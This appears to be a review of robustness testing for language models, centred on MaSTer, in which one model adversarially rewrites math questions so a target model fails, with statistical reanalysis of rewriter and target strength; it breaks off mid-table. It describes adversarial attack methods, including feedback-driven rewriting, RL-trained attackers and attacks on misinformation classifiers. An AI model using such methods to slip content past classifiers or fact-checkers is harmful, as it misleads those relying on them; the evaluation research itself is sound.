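# Attacker strength and rewrite quality in robustness tests of language models

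## How one language model tests another by rewriting questions

A robustness test measures whether a language model still answers a question correctly when the wording changes but the right answer does not. Researchers mostly judge models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage each model gets right. One of the most common is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems with 1,319 test questions. A score of 95% on GSM8K doesn't distinguish a model that can do the arithmetic however the problems are phrased from one that saw the questions in its training data and fails when they are reworded.

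Ordinary users also type less carefully than people who write benchmarks. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small changes to eight common benchmarks, such as typos, stray spaces, padding characters, added context and paraphrases. Average performance fell by up to about 21%, and in 63% of cases a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models. Someone who chooses between two models by their scores on the original benchmarks may therefore choose the one that performs worse on real input.

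### Fixed rules and their limits

Early robustness tests built on GSM8K applied rules that people had written in advance. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems. They filled in names and numbers in sentence templates, such as one about somebody's shoe size, to produce 58,052 test items. Of the problems that the models solved in their original form, no more than 18% were still solved whichever kind of irrelevant sentence was added.

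*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) widened the list to eight kinds of change, including new numbers, an extra operation, a rephrasing, a distracting sentence and a missing premise. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted the 10,552 variants. Human annotators revised 18.85% of them because GPT-4 sometimes changed the answer by accident, wrote an invalid question, or pushed the problem well beyond grade-school level.

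Even rewriting questions by a fixed rule, without a language model, can change more than intended. GSM-Symbolic, another benchmark derived from GSM8K, turns 100 questions into templates and fills each template 50 times with new names and numbers. The original paper reported lower scores across 25 models. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the originals, so some models lost points because the arithmetic was harder.

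Researchers also turned to language models to write the changes partly because a published set of variants is fixed and can end up in training data, just as the original benchmark did. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, lost 1.28 points on GSM-Symbolic and 3.83 on GSM-Plus. When language models had rewritten the stories in those sets, it lost 7.60 and 9.09 points. Memorization would probably explain only part of the gap, because the pipeline also discards many variants on which three reference models agree, as likely to be too easy, and that selection would increase the losses even without memorization.

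The other weakness of a fixed list is that it covers only the failures its writers thought of and tests every model the same way. Some of the older entries now reveal few failures. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that, on grade-school arithmetic, the stronger of four models handled paraphrase, typing noise and reformatting well, but appending conflicting instructions made all four break down.

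The idea of using one language model to look for another's failures came from safety work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes a method in which one model writes test inputs, a second responds, and a classifier picks out the harmful responses. In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied part of this method to benchmark questions. Their rewriting model follows five set principles, such as paraphrasing the question or adding a wrong option to a multiple-choice list. A judge model checks whether the new question is consistent with the original, and if it is not, the rewriting model tries again. This process does not use the answers of the model under test, whereas *ArenaBencher* (2025) uses models' answers to select variants, keeping those that lower the scores of several models at once.

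Using a language model to rewrite questions does not by itself make a test severe. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase questions without aiming to make models fail, so this report calls the results neutral rewrites. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst of the paraphrase types lowered the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.38 points and did not lower that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, while GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.66 points.

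Fixed rules remain in use because they keep tests consistent across research groups. *perturber* (2026) catalogs 68 perturbations and defines each one once, so two groups that apply the same perturbation alter questions in the same way. A rewriter that adapts to each model loses this advantage because each model then gets different questions.

### The rewrite-and-verify loop

MaSTer (Math Stress Tester) is a clear example of the adaptive kind. Hou, Xiao and colleagues introduced it as AR-Checker in June 2025, in *Automatic Robustness Stress Testing of LLMs as Mathematical Problem Solvers*. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the version published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses the present name. The method draws on stress testing in software engineering, where engineers load a program until it breaks.

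The test uses three language models. The target is the model being tested. The rewriter, or attacker, rewrites benchmark questions to make the target fail. The verifier decides whether a rewrite is still the same question with the same answer. The answer key comes from the original benchmark.

For each question the target first got right, the procedure opens a conversation with the rewriter and supplies the question and its answer. The instructions are to write a new version that keeps the core meaning and the answer but makes other models more likely to answer incorrectly. The new version should stay clear and concise while also managing to "introduce complexity without breaking the logical flow". The instructions don't specify any techniques. The rewriter replies with a few sentences about what it plans to try, followed by the rewritten question.

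The target then answers the rewritten question without being given worked examples. Next, the verifier receives the original question, the answer key, the rewrite and the target's response. It compares the two questions, compares the response with the key, and returns one of four verdicts.

| | Target's answer matches the key | Target's answer differs from the key |
|---|---|---|
| Core meaning unchanged | C: the target has coped | D: the attack has succeeded |
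| Core meaning altered | B: the rewrite does not count | A: the rewrite does not count |

After a verdict of A, B or C, the test adds the rewrite, the target's answer and the verdict to the conversation, and the rewriter uses them in its next attempt. The first D ends the attempts on that question.

Hou and colleagues print one complete run. Marie buys a chicken meal for $12, five packs of milk at $3 each, four apples at $1.50 each and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each. She pays $50 in total, and the task is to find how many boxes of pizza she bought. The other items come to $33, which leaves $17, enough for two boxes. In the first round, the rewriter only reorders the shopping list. The target answers correctly, and the verdict is C. In the second round, the rewriter adds two bottles of water and a $2 discount. This changes the problem, because the pizzas would now have to cost $18, which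 is not the price of a whole number of boxes. The target answers incorrectly, but the verdict is A and the attempt does not count. In the third round, the rewriter has Marie pick up three bottles of water and return them before checkout, and adds an instruction to ignore them. The correct answer is again two boxes. The target subtracts the price of the water from $50, leaves out the rest of the shopping and answers five. The verdict is D, and the loop stops.

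By default, MaSTer runs five such conversations, or streams, in parallel for each question, with up to three rounds in each. The attempt budget, the maximum number of rewrites tried per question, is therefore 15. A D in any stream stops all five. In the main experiments, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct serves as both rewriter and verifier. The rewriter runs at temperature 1, so its output varies between attempts, while the target and the verifier run at temperature 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from their output.

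Under the stopping rule, the rewriter needs only one success in 15 attempts, while the target has to withstand them all. Hou and colleagues describe a target as passing only if it answers every variant correctly, but their algorithm is slightly more lenient. If every rewrite changes the question's meaning, the question yields no D and also counts as passed. The outcome therefore depends on how well the rewriter preserves meaning as well as on how well it finds weak spots.

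### What the test reports

Original accuracy is the target's accuracy on the unmodified questions. The failure rate is the share of originally correct questions for which the attack finds a rewrite the target gets wrong. Hou and colleagues call it the test failure rate; other authors use the name attack success rate, for which *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a similar formula. Questions that the target got wrong at the start stay wrong in the count, so accuracy after the attack follows directly:

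accuracy after attack = original accuracy × (1 − failure rate)

The accuracy drop is original accuracy minus accuracy after the attack, in percentage points. For example, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has an original accuracy of 76.42% on GSM8K. In a random sample of 300 questions that it had answered correctly, it failed 192 under attack, a failure rate of 64%. Applying that rate to the whole benchmark gives an accuracy after the attack of 76.42 × (1 − 0.64) = 27.51%, a drop of 48.91 points.

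The drop and the failure rate can rank two targets in opposite orders. The much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct has a failure rate of 94.00, so almost none of its correct answers survive. Yet its drop is only 42.55 points, less than the larger model's, because it started at 45.26 and had fewer correct answers to lose. For this reason *PromptRobust* (2023) reports a relative measure, the performance drop rate, which divides the drop by original accuracy. In MaSTer's scoring the relative drop is simply the failure rate again:

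1 − original accuracy × (1 − failure rate) / original accuracy = failure rate

The two differ in a test like GSM-Plus, where Li and colleagues score variants of every question, including those a model originally got wrong. A model can gain points on these variants as well as lose them, but it cannot gain any under MaSTer's scoring.

All these figures assume that the rewrites are valid, meaning that each is clear, solvable and still has the answer in the key. *RePro* (2026), a system for rewriting mathematics benchmarks, similarly requires that a problem be well defined and feasible and that its reference answer be correct. MaSTer's verifier judges only whether the core meaning has changed, and its instructions include no separate check that the new question has a solution. The valid failure rate, which counts only valid rewrites as successes, can be well below the raw figure. In a related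 task, where a model rewrites factual claims to get them past an automatic fact-checker, *AtomEval* (2026) shows that conventional scoring can substantially overstate an attack's success by counting rewrites that changed the claim.

The number of attempts allowed per question also affects the result. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the target, MaSTer had a failure rate of 64.00%, compared with 48.00% for the GSM-Plus variants that keep the original answer. This comparison favors MaSTer, because it had up to 15 attempts at each question and GSM-Plus had at most eight. When Hou and colleagues made the number of attempts equal, GSM-Plus had the higher failure rate on both targets they tried: 96.70% against 94.00% for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, and 84.00% against 61.67% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small reasoning model. Saving human labor and producing fresh questions are therefore stronger reasons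 for automatic rewriting than the number of failures it finds.

### What a larger drop could mean

The choice of rewriter can presumably change the failure rate as much as the budget can. Hou and colleagues report higher failure rates with GPT-4o as the rewriter than with their usual one, and conclude that the method becomes more effective as rewriters improve. They interpret the result as showing that a more capable rewriter has more knowledge of where models go wrong and so exposes more of their existing weaknesses. Human auditors upheld nearly all of a sample of successful rewrites, which gives this interpretation some support.

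It is still one reading among several. When a stronger rewriter produces a larger drop, the extra failures may come from any mixture of the following:

1. Fragility: the target fails valid rewrites that are no harder than the original.
2. Chance errors: the target gives a wrong answer that it might also have given to the original question on another try.
3. Invalid rewrites: the new question is unclear, has no solution, or no longer has the answer in the key.
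4. Harder questions: the rewrite is valid, but solving it takes more work or more skill than the original did.

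## What happens when the rewriter is replaced by a stronger model

### GPT-4o in place of Qwen2.5-32B

The most direct evidence comes from MaSTer. Hou and colleagues attacked three fairly large open models on GSM8K: Google's Gemma3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B. They attacked each model first with their usual rewriter, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and then with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so in one of the six runs the rewriter and the target were the same model.

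| Target | Failure rate, Qwen2.5-32B as rewriter | Failure rate, GPT-4o as rewriter | Rise | Accuracy drop, Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy drop, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 25.33 | 35.33 | 10.00 | 24.16 | 33.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.00 | 29.33 | 7.33 | 20.75 | 27.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.33 | 29.00 | 1.67 | 26.05 | 27.64 |

GPT-4o produced the higher failure rate on every target. Hou and colleagues conclude that MaSTer's effectiveness "scales positively with the rewriter's capabilities".

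They print no margins of error, but a reader can work them out. MaSTer samples 300 originally correct questions per target on GSM8K, and all six failure rates correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 300. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For Gemma3-27B, the standard error of the rise is √(0.2533 × 0.7467/300 + 0.3533 × 0.6467/300) = 0.037, or 3.7 points, so the rise of 10.0 points is about 2.7 standard errors. The rises for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B are about 2.1 and 0.5 standard errors. Researchers usually consider sampling luck an unlikely explanation from two standard errors, but with three comparisons a stricter threshold of about 2.4 is appropriate, and only the Gemma3-27B result passes it.

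The evidence is stronger when the three targets are averaged. The mean rise is 6.3 points with a standard error of 2.1, so GPT-4o very probably produces more counted failures on targets like these, although any rise from about 2 to about 10 points fits the data. This calculation treats the samples as independent. If both rewriters worked on the same 300 questions, a paired analysis of the questions on which only one of them succeeded would probably give smaller standard errors, but that requires results for each question.

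The small rise for Qwen2.5-72B doesn't establish that larger targets resist stronger rewriters. The gap between its rise of 1.7 and a rise of 10.0 is only 1.6 standard errors.

Changing the rewriter also changed the ranking of the targets by failure rate. The 72B model had the highest failure rate of the three when Qwen2.5-32B was the rewriter and the lowest when GPT-4o was. The gaps between targets are within sampling error in both cases, so neither ranking is reliable. Someone who used the test to choose between these models could still have reached opposite conclusions depending on the rewriter.

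Showing that the failure rate "scales" with the rewriter's capability requires testing several rewriters whose capability has been measured, to see whether the rate keeps rising, levels off or starts to fall. An average difference between two rewriters can't show this, because a line fits any two points.

### Whether anything else changed

A comparison of rewriters is informative only if the rest of the loop stays the same. Hou and colleagues use Qwen2.5-32B as the verifier unless they specify otherwise, and they mention no other verifier for the GPT-4o runs. They did report changing the verifier for a set of harder problems. The verifier therefore almost certainly stayed the same in the GPT-4o runs, which rules out a more lenient verifier as the cause of the rise.

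A fixed verifier can still make more mistakes on one rewriter's questions than on another's. Qwen2.5-32B judges text written by a copy of itself in the default runs, but in the GPT-4o runs it judges text from a different model, which may alter questions in ways that Qwen2.5-32B is worse at detecting. People could check for such changes by reading a sample of GPT-4o's successful rewrites. Hou and colleagues describe human checks of successful rewrites but do not indicate that any of those rewrites came from GPT-4o.

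Against Gemma3-27B, GPT-4o succeeded on 106 questions and Qwen2.5-32B on 76. If GPT-4o's successes included eight more invalid rewrites than Qwen2.5-32B's, the remaining difference would fall just below two standard errors. Thirty more, over a quarter of GPT-4o's successes, would eliminate the difference. With Qwen2.5-32B as the target, one extra invalid rewrite would bring the rise below two standard errors. These figures slightly overstate the effect of invalid rewrites, because the loop stops at its first apparent success and might have found a valid one later.

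Even if every rewrite was valid, GPT-4o might have written harder questions. Hou and colleagues do not report a measure of difficulty for either rewriter's questions.

### What counts as a stronger rewriter

Hou and colleagues also tried a third rewriter, GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. On three small targets, it produced lower failure rates than Qwen2.5-32B, with 89.33 versus 94.00 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, 74.33 versus 78.33 for Gemma-2-2B, and 52.67 versus 64.00 for LLaMA-3-8B. The average difference is 6.67 points, or about 3.5 standard errors, so the evidence that Qwen2.5-32B beats GPT-4o-mini is slightly stronger than the evidence that GPT-4o beats Qwen2.5-32B.

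All three rewriters fit on a single scale of strength if Qwen2.5-32B belongs between the two OpenAI models, which depends on what "stronger" means. The three can't be ranked by size, because OpenAI has not published the size of either of its models. They could be ranked by a general benchmark score, but Hou and colleagues don't do this. The remaining option is to rank them by skill at the task itself. If the failure rate is the only measure of that skill, the claim that stronger rewriters cause more failures is true by definition.

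The claim would be more than a definition if, as Hou and colleagues suggest, better rewriters have more knowledge of models' weaknesses. In one of their experiments, adding 14 rewriting principles (such as replacing synonyms, reordering events and adding irrelevant information) to the rewriter's instructions didn't raise the failure rate. It stayed at 94.00 for LLaMA-3.2-1B and fell from 78.33 to 73.67 for Gemma-2-2B and from 64.00 to 56.33 for LLaMA-3-8B. Giving each stream its own random selection of five principles didn't raise it either. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that the rewriter already had enough knowledge. If so, Qwen2.5-32B wasn't limited by a lack of knowledge of standard tricks, and GPT-4o's advantage presumably came from something else, such as applying the tricks more skillfully.

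Better-chosen hints can have a large effect. In *Dive into Ambiguity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models with reworded commonsense questions. They had a language model label the tricks used in adversarial rewrites, such as presupposition or needless elaboration, and gave these labels to the rewriter as hints. One hint raised the average success rate after 20 attempts from 28.9% to 62.9%. Five hints gave only 31.8% and ten gave 43.4%, and this erratic pattern is a reason for some caution about the 62.9%. Even so, the instructions changed the result far more than the choice of model did. Across three rewriters in the same framework, success after 20 attempts ranged only from 30.5% to 34.4%.

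A rewriter has to change a question enough to make the target model fail while keeping its meaning, and these two goals can conflict. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured both for several models that paraphrased TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. As judged by DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 98.71% of the time, but mostly by producing near copies, with a diversity score of 0.48. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but preserved the meaning only 64.68% of the time. A newer and generally better model can therefore be a milder attacker when it is simply asked to paraphrase.

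Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.89 for diversity and preserved the meaning 96.03% of the time, so within the Qwen2.5 family, the larger model's advantage was almost entirely in validity. *RePro* reports a similar pattern on GSM8K, where 88.31% of rewrites by Qwen3-MAX passed its proof-based checks, compared with 68.55% for Qwen3-32B and 58.87% for Qwen3-8B. Higher validity helps an attacker when a test counts only valid rewrites, but a test that also counts invalid ones can favor the worse rewriter. *AtomEval* examines this possibility with GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B.

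### Rewriters of different sizes from one family

Comparing models from one family best isolates the effect of size, because they share much of their training data and design. Yu and colleagues come closest to this for question rewriting. They trained two rewriters in the same way, starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on eight target models and three sets of factual questions. A failure counts only if the target answered the original question correctly and the judge rates the paraphrase as equivalent.

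The larger rewriter did much better against seven of the eight targets. On TruthfulQA, the share of originally correct questions that a single paraphrase turned into failures rose by 13 to 26 points. For LLaMA-3.1-8B it rose from 29.15% to 55.06%, and for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from 20.82% to 41.85%. On the other two question sets, it rose by 6 to 14 points for these seven targets.

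The stronger rewriter had much less effect on GPT-5 than on most other targets. With a single paraphrase, GPT-5's failure rate rose from 9.82% to 9.91% on SimpleQuestions, from 7.31% to 8.34% on PopQA and from 4.50% to 6.20% on TruthfulQA. With five paraphrases per question, the largest rise was on PopQA, from 13.33% to 17.62%, which is far more than sampling error for nearly 10,000 questions. Across targets, the effect of doubling the rewriter's size ranged from almost nothing to nearly doubling the failure rate.

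Both rewriters are far smaller than GPT-5, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a rewriter closer to GPT-5's own level would do. Size may not be the only relevant difference between the two rewriters. Both practiced on Qwen2.5-3B during training, and the larger one started from that same model. A higher share of equivalent paraphrases would also raise the larger rewriter's failure rate without making any single paraphrase harder for the target.

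An earlier experiment found no consistent benefit from using a larger rewriter. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) attacked classifiers that flag propaganda, false claims, rumors and highly partisan news. They tried six open models as rewriters, including three sizes of Llama and two of Gemma, on 400 examples per task. Their score multiplies attack success by two measures of similarity to the original text, so successful attacks score higher when they change the text less.

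Gemma improved with size on three of the four tasks. On false claims, for example, the score rose from 0.232 with the 2B model to 0.304 with the 9B model. Llama showed no such pattern, and on rumors its score fell from 0.138 at 1B to 0.119 at 3B and 0.101 at 8B. The 1B Llama, the smallest of the six rewriters, had the highest score on both rumors and partisan news.

The method's design probably explains this. The rewriter only rephrases the text and gets no feedback from the classifier. A separate search procedure cuts the rephrasings into small edits and combines them, guided by the classifier's confidence, until the decision changes or the search has used 50 queries. The attack depends mostly on this search, and a 1B model can produce good enough rephrasings for it. In MaSTer, however, the rewriter receives the target's wrong and right answers and uses them to plan its next attempt, so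 a more capable model has more room to improve the attack.

### Training the rewriter for the attack

Training changes a rewriter's skill without changing its size. Yu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. In the first, they rewarded the rewriter for paraphrases that kept the meaning and varied the wording. In the second, the paraphrases also had to make Qwen2.5-3B answer incorrectly. They then compared the untrained model, the model after the first stage and the finished rewriter on TruthfulQA.

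The table below gives the failure rate from a single paraphrase. The figures in parentheses are that rate divided by the share of paraphrases the judge considered equivalent, which approximates the failure rate per equivalent paraphrase. It is approximate because that share covers all of TruthfulQA, including questions the target originally got wrong.

| Rewriter | Paraphrases judged equivalent | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
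|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-3B | 64.68% | 34.0% (52.6%) | 32.9% (50.9%) | 30.3% (46.9%) |
| After the first stage | 80.37% | 39.3% (48.9%) | 40.2% (50.1%) | 38.7% (48.2%) |
| After both stages | 87.46% | 55.1% (63.0%) | 48.0% (54.8%) | 45.5% (52.0%) |

The full training raised the failure rate by 15 to 21 points, but much of that gain came from producing more equivalent paraphrases, the only ones that counted. Yu and colleagues credit their training method with making the paraphrases more effective, yet the first stage raised the failure rate on all three targets without any reward for causing errors. Per equivalent paraphrase, the gain from both stages is about 10 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 4 for Qwen2.5-3B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. With a few hundred questions per target, only the LLaMA gain reaches two standard errors.

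This also affects how to interpret the size comparison and the GPT-4o result. When only valid rewrites count, a rewriter can gain several points by producing fewer invalid ones, without finding any weakness that a weaker rewriter's valid questions would have missed. MaSTer's attackers have up to 15 attempts per question, so an attacker that makes fewer invalid rewrites gets more chances to succeed.

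Yu and colleagues also report that their trained 3B rewriter beat larger models that lacked this training, including Qwen2.5-7B. Training for the task can therefore outweigh a size advantage, at least among small models.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of training more sharply. The target is BERT, a small language model from 2018, used as a classifier for language inference. Given two sentences, it decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker, also built on BERT, picks out up to three of the most influential words or word fragments in the second sentence and tries replacements until the classifier changes its answer. Training adjusts only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters and rewards replacements that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct answer.

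On the three test sets, training the attacker lowered the target's accuracy after the attack from 5.73% to 2.03%, from 3.00% to 0.90% and from 2.10% to 0.80%. The drops are small in percentage points, at most 3.7, because the untrained attacker had already defeated the target on at least 94% of the sentences, but training removed about two-thirds of the target's remaining correct answers. The average number of queries fell from 32 to 16 on one test set and from 18 to 13 on another, but rose from 14 to 15 on the third.

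Nearly zero accuracy hides any further difference between attackers, so it is better to compare two rewriters on targets that neither can defeat almost every time. The attack also has no verifier to check that the correct label still applies after the rewrite. Chen and colleagues use an automatic score, which improved with training, to measure how similar the two versions are. In one printed example, the attacker replaces the final period with the letter "g", which leaves the meaning recoverable, but replacing three important words could easily turn a statement that follows from the premise into one that doesn't.

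### Swaps that made little difference

Wang and colleagues compared three rewriters with an unusually wide gap in general ability. GPT-4.1 came out in 2025, and LLaMA2-13B, a much weaker open model, came out in 2023. After 20 attempts, GPT-4.1 had succeeded on 32.8% of the questions, LLaMA2-13B on 34.4% and GPT-3.5-turbo on 30.5%. The set has only 128 questions, so the highest and lowest rates differ by about five questions, which is less than one standard error. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack doesn't depend on a particular rewriter.

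That conclusion may not hold at smaller budgets. After five attempts, GPT-4.1 had succeeded on 28.9% of the questions and LLaMA2-13B on 19.5%. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but it suggests that a better rewriter might succeed sooner while a weaker one catches up with more attempts. If so, the measured advantage of a strong rewriter would depend on the attempt budget and could disappear when the budget is large.

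Two other studies swapped one rewriter for another, but the rewrites were not meant to cause errors. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), models decide whether a table or figure supports a scientific claim. The main experiments use OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to rewrite the claims, for example to polish them for reviewers or make them more cautious. As a check, the paper repeats four kinds of rewrite with Google's Gemma-4-31B and measures how the confidence of one target, Qwen3-VL-8B, changes.

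Cautious rewrites raised the target's estimated probability that a true claim was supported by 0.054 with gpt-oss-120b and by 0.056 with Gemma-4-31B. Inserting a single hedging or decorative word also gave similar shifts with both rewriters. The exception was rewriting to impress reviewers, which lowered the estimated probability for false claims by 0.021 with gpt-oss-120b and by 0.003 with Gemma-4-31B. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so even this difference may be noise.

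*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) paired Mistral-7B with Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice science questions and found that accuracy dropped by 6 to 10 points whichever model answered. The models are similar in size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the rewriter's strength. Like the study by Wu and colleagues, it tested neutral rewrites. Knowledge of a target's weaknesses is of little use to a rewriter that isn't instructed to cause failures, so similar results from such rewriters are compatible with a real advantage for GPT-4o in MaSTer.

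None of these comparisons includes a recent frontier model as an adversarial rewriter. Hou and colleagues did use GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to attack reasoning models on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. But GPT-5 was the only rewriter in that experiment, so the results don't show whether a weaker rewriter would have caused fewer failures. Comparing them with the GSM8K results wouldn't isolate the rewriter's effect either, because GPT-5 also served as the verifier, and the target models and the difficulty of the problems were different.

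## What happens when the target is stronger

The same rewriter succeeds less often against stronger targets. Hou and colleagues attacked five fairly small models on GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-32B as the rewriter and verifier. The strongest model's failure rate was half the weakest model's, but the accuracy drop was nearly the same.

| Target | Original accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Failure rate | Accuracy drop |
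|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 45.26 | 2.71 | 94.00 | 42.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.15 | 13.68 | 78.33 | 49.47 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.42 | 27.51 | 64.00 | 48.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 83.09 | 31.85 | 61.67 | 51.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.34 | 48.63 | 47.33 | 43.71 |

The drop in accuracy stays between 42 and 52 points because it equals original accuracy times failure rate, and the models with higher original accuracy tend to have lower failure rates. Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps more than half of its correct answers, but it started with twice as many as LLaMA-3.2-1B.

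The relationship is regular enough to write down. If A is original accuracy as a fraction, the failure rate of each of these five models is within about 0.06 of 1.39 − A. The drop is then roughly

A × (1.39 − A)

This value peaks at 0.48 when A is about 0.70, and is 0.42 for the weakest model and 0.43 for the strongest. Five points are too few to establish a general rule, but the formula shows why a model in the middle of the range can have the largest drop without being the most fragile.

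### Which measure answers which question

LLaMA-3.2-1B is the most fragile of the five models by failure rate but the most robust by accuracy drop. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a small reasoning model, has the largest accuracy drop, which Hou and colleagues take as a sign that rewriting significantly disrupts such models. But the model's failure rate is the second lowest of the five and within sampling error of LLaMA-3-8B's, so it gives little support for this interpretation.

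The failure rate is the better measure of fragility because it is the probability that a correct answer is lost under attack. The drop is the number of points a published score loses under attack, which matters to someone deciding how far to discount that score. Someone choosing between models would care more about accuracy after the attack, which rises from 2.71 to 48.63 in the table.

Failure rates are not directly comparable between targets because each rate comes from a different set of questions. The 300 questions for LLaMA-3.2-1B come from the 45% of GSM8K that it solved, and these are presumably easier than the 92% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved. The gap between the two models' failure rates would probably be wider on a shared set of questions.

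The drop in accuracy can be misleading when the original accuracy is low. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, LLaMA-3-8B's original accuracy is only 29.20, so no attack could lower it by more than 29.20 points. The drop is 23.20 points, less than half the drop on GSM8K, but the failure rate is higher, at 79.45 compared with 64.00.

Stronger targets do lose less accuracy when original accuracy is already near its maximum. The three larger models that Hou and colleagues attacked on GSM8K had original accuracies of 94% to 95%, and the same rewriter lowered them by only 21 to 26 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only two or three points lower on the original questions, but its failure rate was about twice theirs, so original accuracy near the top of a benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model will withstand an attack.

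CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, is an exception to the general pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B had the highest original accuracy of the four models tested there, 79.07, but a failure rate of 66.33. LLaMA-3-8B had an original accuracy of 75.84 and a failure rate of 32.33. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) that Hou and colleagues set for everything except their competition problems. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and a more complicated question could make it run out of tokens.

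### The same pattern with other kinds of rewriting

Yu and colleagues attacked eight targets with the same trained 3B rewriter. On SimpleQuestions, with five paraphrases per question, the failure rate was 86.70% for Qwen2.5-3B, 50.28% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.04% for GPT-5. Multiplying each rate by the target's original accuracy gives accuracy losses of 18.4, 21.6 and 14.3 points, respectively. The loss is between 14 and 22 points for all eight targets.

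The ranking of targets also depends on the number of paraphrases. On PopQA, a single paraphrase made DeepSeek-R1 fail 49.76% of the questions it had answered correctly, the highest rate among the eight targets, compared with 37.60% for Qwen2.5-3B. With five paraphrases, the rate was 65.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82.20% for Qwen2.5-3B. Across paraphrases, DeepSeek-R1's failures must fall on the same questions more often than Qwen2.5-3B's do.

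Neutral rewrites give a similar result. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested six sizes of Qwen3 on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks of meaning. On GSM8K, the 32B model lost slightly more accuracy on average than the 0.6B model (5.4 points compared with 4.4), even though it had a much smaller share of questions with inconsistent results across wordings (16.49% compared with 47.55%).

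This helps explain an apparently opposite finding. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) replaced words with synonyms in three benchmarks and tested 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of 0.84 between model size and accuracy drop). They conclude that larger models are less robust on this task.

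MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. A small model that scores just above that has little knowledge to lose. The last column below therefore divides the drop in accuracy by the number of points the model scored above 25%.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop | Drop as a share of accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
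| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, size makes almost no difference in the Gemma family, and the larger Qwen models are more robust than the smallest. The correction is rough because models don't guess evenly among the options. On the other two benchmarks, which test reading comprehension and clinical reasoning, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models tended to lose fewer points even before any correction.

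Comparing models with equal original accuracy avoids the problem. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports such a case, in which models received the same text split into unusual tokens. On a multilingual set of arithmetic problems, Qwen3 models from 4B to 14B all scored 44 to 45 with normal tokenization, but the relative loss in accuracy from the unusual tokens fell from 21.09% to 16.21% as model size increased.

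The benefit of a larger model also depends on the type of change. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered the reasoning steps given to models. Larger models were far more robust to planted arithmetic errors, but size made almost no difference with superfluous steps because models of every size already handled them well. An adaptive rewriter chooses its own changes, so its choices could affect how large a stronger target's advantage appears.

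### Competition problems

Hou and colleagues tested stronger targets on AIME 2025, with GPT-5 as both rewriter and verifier. They report failure rates of 23%, 50% and 60%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the counts behind these percentages are easy to recover. The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for each failure rate.

| Target | Solved originally | Solved after attack | Problems lost | Failure rate | 95% interval |
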